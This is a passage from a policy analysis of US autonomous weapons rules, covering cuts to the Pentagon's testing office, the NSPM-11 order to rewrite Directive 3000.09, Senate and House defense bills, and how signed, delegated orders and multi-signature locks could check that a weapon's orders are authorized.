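| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The listed units account for only 89 of the 126 original positions. The difference may be due to the office abolishing two other directorates, one of which covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Some authorized positions were also unfilled. A defense official said in 2025 that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military members before the order, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

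Among the warfare units, land warfare has regained the fewest positions. If the Army's hypothetical loitering munition were on the office's oversight list, it would probably go to a unit with five positions instead of 19. GAO also heard of gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. These gaps matter particularly for autonomous weapons, which may have to work through jamming, because a tester who does not understand jamming may not notice that a trial was too easy.

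The remaining staff also lost support, according to GAO findings quoted in a letter to Hegseth from members of the House and Senate armed services committees, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. Hegseth had ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's test data, and staff could not use its central database for about two months. They also had less access to the secure rooms they needed for classified work. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Their lower-ranking replacements may find it harder to challenge a general about a weapon the service wants.

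The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, and others because they had ended or merged, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop.

A larger gap concerns weapons that the Pentagon buys through the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some traditional steps. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Its staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid the operational testing legally required of major programs. Directive 3000.09 applies however the Pentagon buys a weapon, so a drone on the fast route still needs realistic tests. But the three signatories may have to rely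 on results from the service that wants the drone, without an independent assessment for comparison.

Hegseth defended the cuts to the office by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hurt the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025, Hegseth made the argument more broadly, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." By this reasoning, waiting for a well-tested weapon may put soldiers in more danger than using an imperfect one.

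This argument has some merit. Delays in wartime can lead to deaths, the services have their own test teams, and GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. GAO also found no confirmed case in which the cuts had let a weapon reach troops with an undetected fault, though such faults are hard to find, especially with fewer people looking for them. GAO warned only of a greater risk of "undocumented shortfalls".

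The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than for most others. When a new radio fails, its users usually notice and can report it. A munition that mistakes a truck for a launcher may destroy the evidence of its error, so its operator may never learn what it hit. Testing before use is the best chance to find such an error, so accepting more risk at that stage makes little sense. The lawmakers also complained that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganization.

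The office may shrink further. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress had already ordered the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports described how major weapons had performed in tests, including faults that still needed fixing. Because the senior reviews are secret, the reports were one of the few places where an outsider might have learned that an autonomous weapon did not work as promised.

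## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the bills to put it into law

NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update of Directive 3000.09. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest known.

### Late or unpublished

The update is probably late. Just Security still treated it as unfinished in late July, and there has been no public sign of a new version since. Ninety days was a short time to rewrite such a detailed policy. Missing the deadline also carries no penalty, because the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government.

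The Pentagon could instead have issued the update without publishing it, since it keeps a restricted website for its policies as well as a public one. But both earlier versions were public, and companies that build autonomous weapons need to know the rules. The Pentagon also has to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so if Hegseth signed a new version on 3 September, Congress should have known by 3 October. The memorandum ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues by the same deadline, and some rules on autonomous weapons may have gone there.

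NSPM-11 does not mention the 2023 directive's definitions, exemptions, signatories, waiver or standard of human judgment, so nobody outside the government can tell whether these will change until a new text appears. Hegseth could keep the senior review, shorten it or extend it to more weapons, and in each case claim to have followed the order.

### What NSPM-11 orders

NSPM-11 is the White House's general policy on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies, and its order to update the directive is one sentence long. The Secretary must review the directive every year to account for AI's changing capabilities. The directive must ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and be consistent with the memorandum's broader policy.

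An official could cite that policy as a reason either to shorten the senior review or to keep it. The policy directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but its passage on accountability does not mention lethal force.

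"Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This may be weaker than the existing principle that military AI must be governable, which requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. A munition would arguably meet the new definition even if engineers could correct its software only after it had hit the wrong vehicle.

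A yearly review is a big change, since the Pentagon's ordinary rules allow up to ten years before it must update or cancel a directive. Frequent reviews could keep the policy up to date, but they could also make it less stable. A weapon may take several years to get from formal development to fielding, so its developers could face different rules at the senior review before fielding than at the one before development.

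The memorandum is more specific about suppliers. The government must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* says that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The article applies the approval condition to every kind of interference. The memorandum's wording could also apply it only to material changes, in which case a company could not keep an off switch even if the government agreed.

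On either interpretation, the rule covers what a company *can* do as well as what it does. A supplier that promised never to use its off switch would still have to give it up. The rule may cause trouble for OpenAI, whose agreement with the Pentagon predates the memorandum by about three months. OpenAI runs its own safety software in the cloud, and if that software can block forbidden uses, it can also block uses the military wants.

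As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. These limits are stricter than the directive's rules on waiving the senior review.

Outside lawyers and advocates expect large changes. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both were published within a week of the order, before there was a new directive, so they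 assess the order's direction.

### Two readings of "respect the chain of command"

The instruction that AI must respect the chain of command could mean that a system has to check whether an order comes from someone entitled to give it, or that it simply has to do what the military tells it.

The memorandum's definition of the chain of command supports the authority-checking reading. It describes a "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". A captain who orders an attack reserved for a general has not been properly designated to authorize it. The memorandum also refers separately to "operational authorities", which would add little if an AI system only had to obey whoever was at the controls.

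The context supports the obedience reading. The White House issued the memorandum after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the bar on vendors addresses the same complaint, that a company might overrule commanders. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", whoever sets them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to preserving "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command", which concerns people answering for what a system does.

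| Event | If the AI must check authority | If the AI must only obey its user |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier tries to switch the system off | The system keeps working | The system keeps working |
| A captain with a valid login orders an attack reserved for a general | The system blocks the order or refers it to the general | The system carries it out |
| A general with the necessary authority orders an obviously unlawful attack | The system carries it out unless it also checks lawfulness | The system carries it out |

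Even if the White House cared only about obedience, some check on authority would be necessary. A system that obeys anyone with a valid login would help the captain defy the general. To obey the right person, the system or the people running it need a way to identify that person and confirm what the general has delegated.

The memorandum's text gives less support for a check on lawfulness. Its definition describes what a chain of command is for, but does not instruct the Pentagon to build a machine that judges whether an attack is legal. A president who wanted such a machine would surely have asked for it more directly. A lawyer could still argue that a commander who orders a crime is outside the chain of command as the memorandum defines it, because the objective is unlawful.

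The White House probably meant mainly to stop companies from interfering with military decisions. The wording still gives the Pentagon a good basis for putting authority checks into the updated directive, but it doesn't clearly require them.

### Gallego's questions and the case for speed

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order and asked for answers by 26 June. His six questions concern:

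- how the new directive will prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or by troops who follow an AI system's targeting recommendations
- whether the Pentagon has studied if adversaries want to exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against US bases
- how it is balancing speed against the risk that an enemy will manipulate weapons into causing such accidents
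- what protects civilians in the countries that host US forces
- whether the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often
- who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has its own staff for this

Gallego's most original argument in the letter is that an accident with an autonomous weapon could endanger US access to bases abroad. Suppose US forces keep loitering munitions in an allied country, and an enemy uses decoys to trick one into hitting a bus there. The ally might close its airspace or expel the American unit, which could hurt the United States more than losing the munition or missing the target. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident. Gallego cites no case of this happening, but the risk counters the common claim that thorough testing only slows the military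 down.

Gallego did not ask whether the Pentagon would change the three signatures, the exemptions or the waiver, or whether a weapon would check its orders, though those questions would have been easier to answer with a yes or no. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

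Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, before his deadline, and no answer appears to have become public since. A defense official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributed a similar rule to the directive, but the 2023 text contains no such rule. If the update applied the official's words to every engagement, it would be much stricter than either earlier version and would forbid a munition that finds its own targets when jammed.

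NSPM-11 argues for faster adoption on the grounds that earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" kept advanced technology from troops while rivals used autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any AI policy may be outdated six months later and that the United States has to be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities.

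Rounds's point is a good argument for reviewing the directive every year but a weaker one for rewriting it in 90 days, because the directive's definitions do not depend on a particular technology. Faster technological change does not reduce the need for testing either, since every new version of the software may bring new errors. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to prioritize reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to want weapons that work, but those incentives are better protection for their own troops than for civilians.

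The Pentagon is meanwhile organizing for wider use of autonomous weapons. Vincent reported on 2 December that the leaders of Project Agincourt, whose chief executive is Owen West, had issued guidance for setting up the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. That work is going ahead although no updated directive is publicly available.

### The Senate committee's framework

In June 2026, several senators, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on autonomous weapons. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it would cover most of today's guided missiles.

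The Senate Armed Services Committee put many of these ideas into its annual defense bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the text mostly follows a bill from Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of Kelly's. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as ensuring that humans keep authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the framework, giving it support from both parties. The framework also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

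| Subject | January 2023 directive | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Supervision after launch | Not always necessary | Systems must allow operators to supervise them |
| Stopping an attack | Limits on time and area; clear controls for switching functions on and off | A means of intervention or termination, and fail-safes that enable manual control |
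| Records | Technologies that relevant personnel can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | Testing and continued monitoring | The same, plus a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Senior review | Department policy | Federal law |

The rules on supervision and termination could change the policy most. Under the directive, strict limits on time and area may be enough for the Army's hypothetical loitering munition when jamming cuts its link. The munition would be illegal if the Senate text requires that an operator be able to intervene throughout an attack, but the Army could still use it if the text requires only that it support supervision while the link works and shut itself down when it reaches those limits. Congress would need to specify which.

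The record-keeping rule would help investigators find out why a munition selected a truck instead of a launcher. The munition would have to transmit the record before impact or leave a copy somewhere safe, which is hard under jamming. A record of target selection might also not show who ordered the attack.

"Ultimate human responsibility" is less useful as a test for engineers, because an investigator can hold a commander responsible after an attack even if the commander knew little about the target beforehand. NOTUS also found that the bill did not specify what human judgment would involve in planning an attack, although the other requirements at least specify what equipment a person must have.

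The incident repository would fill a gap. If the Army's software mistook cranes for launchers, the Navy could find out before buying something similar. Records of near misses would be especially useful because the same fault may kill someone the next time. The committee would also require the operational testing office to ensure that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", which is a large task for an office that the Pentagon is shrinking.

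**Nuclear weapons.** The Senate committee would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A group of Democrats and one Republican sought a similar ban in 2023. The issue has become more pressing because NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and the guidance issued with it, which had barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting too, but the committee left that out, so AI could still recommend targets to a president who has only minutes to decide.

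### The House version and the December text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was introduced in May. The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June would direct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but it is less detailed and leaves more decisions to the department. The Pentagon could consider a safeguard without adopting it, though the House could argue that this approach avoids fixing technical rules in law.

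Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged the Senate and House Armed Services Committees to give service members final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The group also cited its own poll, in which 75% of Americans agreed that lethal decisions should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. The poll does little to help Congress choose between the bills, since supporters of the existing directive would also agree with that principle.

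Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust guardrails in the final act.

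The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the compromise bill. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which negotiators normally write to explain how they settled the differences between the two chambers. The bill did not have a number yet, so it was not yet law.

The parts of the December bill on procurement and on research and testing contain no section on the senior review or human judgment. Whether the Senate framework survived, including the nuclear ban, is unconfirmed, because it could be in another part of the bill. Congress put its 2024 rule on changes to the directive in the research part of that year's act, but put the later rules on annual reports and waivers among the general provisions.

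The December text does include some related provisions. Section 212 covers the deputy directors of the operational testing office and the availability of its annual reports, apparently in response to the loss of the office's senior deputies and the removal of its reports from the Pentagon's website. Other sections cover autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defenses against small drones. Congress is evidently encouraging some autonomous systems, whatever it decides about the review.

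### What a statute would change

If Congress wrote the senior review into law, the Secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive it either, because Hegseth gave that board power only over "non-statutory requirements". The President could order another rewrite of the directive, but the new version would have to comply with the statute. The Deputy Secretary might still be able to waive the review for urgent military need if Congress also copied that exception from the directive.

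A statute would also narrow what the Pentagon's "any lawful use" contracts allow. If the law required the three signatures, skipping them would make the use unlawful and therefore outside the contract. An AI company might still be afraid to object after what happened to Anthropic, but it would have a much better argument.

Congress can make a rule last beyond the year's defense bill by writing it into the US Code. It did this with the duty to report waivers, which ETO AGORA lists as an amendment to Title 10, the part of the code that governs the armed forces. But that duty would have little effect if the Pentagon abolished the review. A stronger law would state the requirements itself and leave only technical details to the directive.

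Even under a strong law, courts would be reluctant to review a military attack, and relatives of the dead would not gain a right to sue unless Congress created one. A law addressed to the Defense Department would not bind the CIA. A president might also argue that some restrictions interfere with the constitutional power to command the armed forces. That argument would be stronger against a rule on a particular attack than against a rule on how the Pentagon buys and tests weapons.

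The main drawback of a statute is that Congress could not correct it as quickly as the Pentagon can correct a directive. If lawmakers copied the 2023 definition of a "specific target group" into law, its unclear boundaries could stay in force for years. Requirements such as three approvals, realistic tests and a record of each failure are much less likely to go out of date. Horowitz, who generally defends flexible rules, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

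## How a weapon could check that an order is authorized

Since the 1960s, US nuclear weapons have had **permissive action links**, coded locks in or attached to the weapon that prevent anyone from arming or launching it without the correct code. Directive 3000.09 does not expressly require an autonomous weapon to verify who gave an order, so these locks are the closest working precedent for a similar check that an order is authorized.

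### The locks Kennedy ordered in 1962

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear storage sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory. At one air base, Agnew noticed West German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear weapons, which the German pilots virtually controlled. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts that Agnew asked the young American guard what he would do if the pilots ran to their planes without permission. The guard was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot the bombs.

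President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, required locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. In an accompanying memo, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to be finished by August 1964.

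Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

He thought the available locks would "certainly deter unauthorized use" by the forces holding the weapons. The last purpose would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tampered with the lock. The third purpose matters most for autonomous weapons, because an officer who exceeds their authority may already have the weapon and know how to use it.

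The memo also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, so how much the lock restricted use depended on who had it. Troops could not use the weapon alone if only a distant headquarters had the code, but if the American officer guarding the weapon had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock.

The military resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. Officials changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, hoping it would sound less restrictive. Commanders eventually saw that the locks would let them spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, while still controlling their use. But progress was slow, and in 1981 about half the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

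### "Always" and "never"

The chapter *Nuclear Surety* in the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook says that people who work with nuclear weapons speak of an "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the President authorizes them and never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, credits Peter Feaver with calling this a dilemma. For example, a lock that stops an unauthorized launch will also stop an authorized one if the code fails to arrive.

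The history of the Minuteman missile shows how a military can have a lock and get little protection from it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, writes that until 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with a panel set to eight zeros, a code they all knew (Blair 2015). The military told Congress it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

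Blair has the better evidence. He quotes the 1973 revision of a technical manual, which told crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. He also quotes a declassified Air Force history, which describes the 1977 change as removing the enabling code from the launch center. After that, a crew could unlock its missiles only with a code that arrived in the launch order. Before 1977, the crew already had the code, whatever its digits were, so entering it could not show that anyone higher up had approved a launch.

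The Air Force made the change because it wanted fewer crews. Each crew would have more frequent shifts, so the Air Force decided to let one of the two officers nap on duty. It then needed a technical safeguard to replace the second officer's oversight.

Even a well-guarded code proves only that the person entering it has the code, not that the order is lawful or the target correct. After nuclear crews enable a missile, which readies it but does not launch it, they must also give what the Air Force calls a launch vote, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's website. Two officers can catch a false order or refuse an obviously criminal one, but their main job is to confirm that the order is authentic. The system guards against subordinates launching without the President's authorization, but it does very little to restrain a president.

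The rule behind these safeguards comes from another Pentagon directive, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013). It requires measures to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a nuclear weapon except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority". It defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility, not eliminating it. Ashton Carter signed this directive in April 2013. The original directive on autonomous weapons, which he had signed five months earlier, has no such rule about competent authority.

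### From a code to a signed order

A nuclear-style code would carry too little information for the Army's hypothetical loitering munition. The Army might use hundreds of these munitions a week, on the orders of many commanders with different limits. The code could show that somebody had approved an attack, but not that the approval covered only air-defense launchers in one part of the desert until 14:40.

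The commander's device can create a **digital signature** by combining the text of the order with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the secret key was used to sign that exact text. If someone changes one digit of the order's coordinates, the signature no longer matches.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way for users to give limited authority to AI agents that do tasks such as booking flights. The user signs a "delegation token" that identifies both the user and the agent, limits what the agent may do, and states when the permission expires or how to check whether the user has canceled it. The token can also specify where other services should record what the agent did. The design extends the protocols that already let a calendar app read someone's account.

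South and colleagues distinguish authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that person or agent may do. A captain who orders an attack reserved for a general would pass authentication but should fail authorization.

Nobody in the sources for this design has tested it on a munition, but the same principles could work as follows.

1. Before the Army issues the munition to a unit, technicians install the combatant commander's public key in its lock. This is the one authority the lock accepts without further proof.
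2. The combatant commander signs a delegation to a brigade commander. It covers attacks on air-defense launchers in a desert sector for seven days, but excludes land within five kilometers of a town.
3. The brigade commander signs an order for one munition. The order names the target class, the search area, the time window and the applicable version of the rules of engagement.
4. The lock checks the signatures and limits before launch, then checks each possible target against the order during the flight.
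5. The launch station records the order, the delegation and the result of each check it can observe.

Each further delegation can narrow the permissions but cannot widen them, a property that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls cryptographic attenuation. The brigade commander could therefore give a battalion commander a smaller area or fewer days, but not permission to attack near towns.

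Commanders also need a way to take authority back. The survey describes a system, VERA, that preserves access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent line of authorization is still valid. That would be a bad rule for a weapon, though it makes sense for office software, because a general who cancels an attack needs it canceled even if another officer also approved it.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol for business transactions with two other features a weapon could use. It checks a person's authority against the organization's current record, so an officer who lost command at noon could not sign an order at one o'clock. It also counts each transaction against a total and issues a credential that works only once. The single-use credential would keep a copied order from launching a second munition, and the total would let a general limit a brigade to, say, 20 launches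 a day.

The lock should be ordinary software, separate from the AI that recognizes targets. South and colleagues argue that fixed, machine-readable permissions limit an AI agent even if someone tricks it or it misinterprets its instructions. They do not consider plain language reliable enough on its own. A list of map coordinates avoids the ambiguity of an order such as "Attack launchers near the river, but stay well clear of the town." An AI could help an officer turn that order into coordinates, as long as the officer reviewed them before signing.

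Only some rules of engagement will fit this format. A minimum distance from a town is easy to encode, but a duty to take "feasible precautions" is not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal instruments that software evaluates before an AI agent acts. It applies the idea to military mission plans but leaves lethal weapons to later work. When the instruments do not settle a question, the proposed system can send it to a named person with a record of who authorized the agent. The munition could refer questions this way before launch, but not after jamming has cut the link.

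### The acceptance test

The check has two parts, one before launch and one before an attack. For an order *o* at time *t*, the lock permits a launch only if five conditions all hold (∧ means "and"):

**Launch(o, t) = Signed(o) ∧ Delegated(o) ∧ InTime(o, t) ∧ Current(o, t) ∧ Unused(o)**

- *Signed* means that every required signature matches the text of the order.
- *Delegated* means that an unbroken chain of signed delegations connects the signer to the combatant commander, and that each step stays within the one above it. In symbols, scope(order) ⊆ scope(brigade commander) ⊆ scope(combatant commander), where ⊆ means "lies entirely within".
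- *InTime* means that neither the order nor any delegation behind it has expired or has yet to begin.
- *Current* means that the lock's latest list of canceled orders and delegations is no more than *L* minutes old and includes none of those it is relying on.
- *Unused* means that the order has not already launched a munition.

After a permitted launch, the munition may attack an object *x* only if:

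**Attack(o, x, t) = InTime(o, t) ∧ Current(o, t) ∧ InArea(o, x) ∧ InClass(o, x)**

The last two conditions mean that the object is inside the search area and belongs to the target class. If any condition fails, the munition does not attack.

Take an order to search a 10-by-10-kilometer square for launchers from 14:00 to 14:40, with *L* set at 30 minutes.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | All five launch conditions hold | The lock permits the launch |
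| 14:04 | The munition receives a new cancellation list, then jamming cuts the link | The search continues |
| 14:25 | The software identifies a launcher inside the square; the list is 21 minutes old | The lock permits an attack |
| After 14:34, if it has found nothing | The list is more than 30 minutes old | The lock forbids any attack and the munition disarms |
| 14:40 | The order expires | An attack would be forbidden even with a working link |

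If the brigade commander had moved the square north, so that one corner was four kilometers from a town, the order's area would no longer lie entirely within the delegation. The *Delegated* condition would fail, the lock would block the launch, and the brigade commander would have to ask the general. The captain's order would fail the same condition because nobody had delegated this authority to the captain.

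If the general canceled the attack at 14:10 while the link was down, the munition would not receive the message and could still attack at 14:25. *L* is therefore the longest time that a canceled order can remain usable. If *L* were zero, an enemy could stop every attack by jamming the link, but at 40 minutes or more, a cancellation might never take effect during this flight.

The Air Force faced the same choice with nuclear bombers during the Cold War. Under "Fail Safe", bombers could take off on an alert but would not continue to their targets "unless specifically instructed to do so", according to an Air Force chief of staff quoted in a policy brief (European Leadership Network, 2025). That rule suits nuclear weapons because an unwanted attack could be catastrophic, but it would make the loitering munition nearly useless under jamming. A limit on how long the munition may continue without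 contact is a compromise, and the commander should choose it for each mission. If a ceasefire might begin within the hour, a five-minute limit would be safer than a 30-minute one.

Defensive weapons would need a different kind of order. Nobody can sign a separate order for each missile approaching a ship, but the captain could sign one that lets the Phalanx gun fire at incoming missiles for the next 12 hours. A failed check could also do more harm, since the ship may sink if the gun wrongly stops, while the Army loses a munition and perhaps a target if a munition wrongly disarms. So the Navy might reasonably accept an older cancellation list for the gun than the Army would for the munition.

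Detailed orders can also make forces too rigid. *Meaningful human command* (2023) cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces. Commanders sometimes have to depart from a plan, and a lock that enforced outdated limits could keep them from responding to the current threat. Broader delegations would solve this, but *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on AI-controlled robots, points out that a signature does not prevent misuse if the signed policy is too broad. Letting generals issue new delegations within minutes would probably be better than giving every brigade wide authority in advance.

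The record of these checks should be tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect later changes. Each entry can contain a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. This works only if someone outside the unit keeps a copy for comparison. Investigators could then establish who authorized a launch, even if they could not recover the munition's sensor data from its last seconds.

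### Requiring several signatures

A stolen key would let someone sign a false order, and a single signer might be asleep, dead or out of radio contact when troops need an approval. Requiring more than one signature can reduce the risk of a false order but may make it more likely that a needed signer is unavailable.

Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 1% chance of being compromised and each signer has a 5% chance of being unreachable, independently of the others.

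| Rule | Enough keys compromised for a false order | Too few signers reachable for a real one |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two signers | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three signers | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three signers | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

If an order requires two of three signatures, a false order needs at least two compromised keys. If each key independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%. Approval is impossible if at least two signers are unreachable. If each signer independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable, the probability is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

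Two-of-three approval therefore does better than a single signer on both counts. This partly answers the Joint Chiefs' old objection that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The answer is only partial because the Joint Chiefs were comparing a lock with no lock, and because collecting two signatures takes time.

The result depends on the signers being independent. Suppose all three work for the same general and will sign whatever the general tells them to. If there is a 1% chance that the general orders an attack that only someone more senior can authorize, there is at least a 1% chance of an unauthorized attack. That is more than 30 times the figure in the table, and adding a fourth or fifth signer who also obeys the general would not lower it. The chance of reaching the signers also depends on independence. If all three rely on one radio relay that fails 5% of the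 time, troops will be unable to get approval at least 5% of the time.

Two-of-three approval also protects less well against a dishonest signer than against a thief. Suppose the brigade commander holds one of the three keys and wants to launch an illegal attack, and each of the other two officers has an independent 10% chance of agreeing. The commander needs only one of them, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the rule required one particular officer's signature in addition to the commander's, the chance would be 10%. The third signer makes the system more reliable but also gives the commander a second person to ask. A better rule might let the third officer sign only after someone other than the commander confirms that the second is unreachable.

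For ordinary attacks, signatures from two officers in the same brigade may be enough, since the most likely problems are mistakes and lost keys. For attacks near towns, or launches of hundreds of munitions at once, at least one signer's career should not depend on the commander who wants the attack. That signer will usually be farther away and harder to reach, so this protection has a real military disadvantage.

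### What the lock cannot judge

The launch test covers only facts that commanders can record as a signature, a list or a number, which leaves out many of the most important questions about an attack.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Who signed the order? | The lock |
| Did that person have the authority? | The lock, if the delegations are up to date |
| Is the order within its limits of area, time and target class? | The lock |
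| Is the order still in force? | The lock, except for cancellations it has not received |
| Is this vehicle a launcher? | Recognition software, with some errors |
| Would civilian harm be excessive for the military gain? | A person |
| Is the operation itself lawful? | A person |

Recognizing the vehicle is the weakest part of the attack test. A signature check will almost never accept a forged order, but recognition software makes errors, so an authorized munition can still hit a truck by mistake. Authority checks also cannot correct bad intelligence. If analysts wrongly label a school as a military site and a general with the authority to order an attack on it signs the order, the order can pass every authority check.

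Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed in the late 2000s that machines could also make some of the legal judgments. His "ethical governor" would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon's trigger. It would block any attack that the law of war or the rules of engagement forbade, or that the mission did not call for. If an attack was permitted, the governor would then look for ways to reduce harm to civilians while carrying it out.

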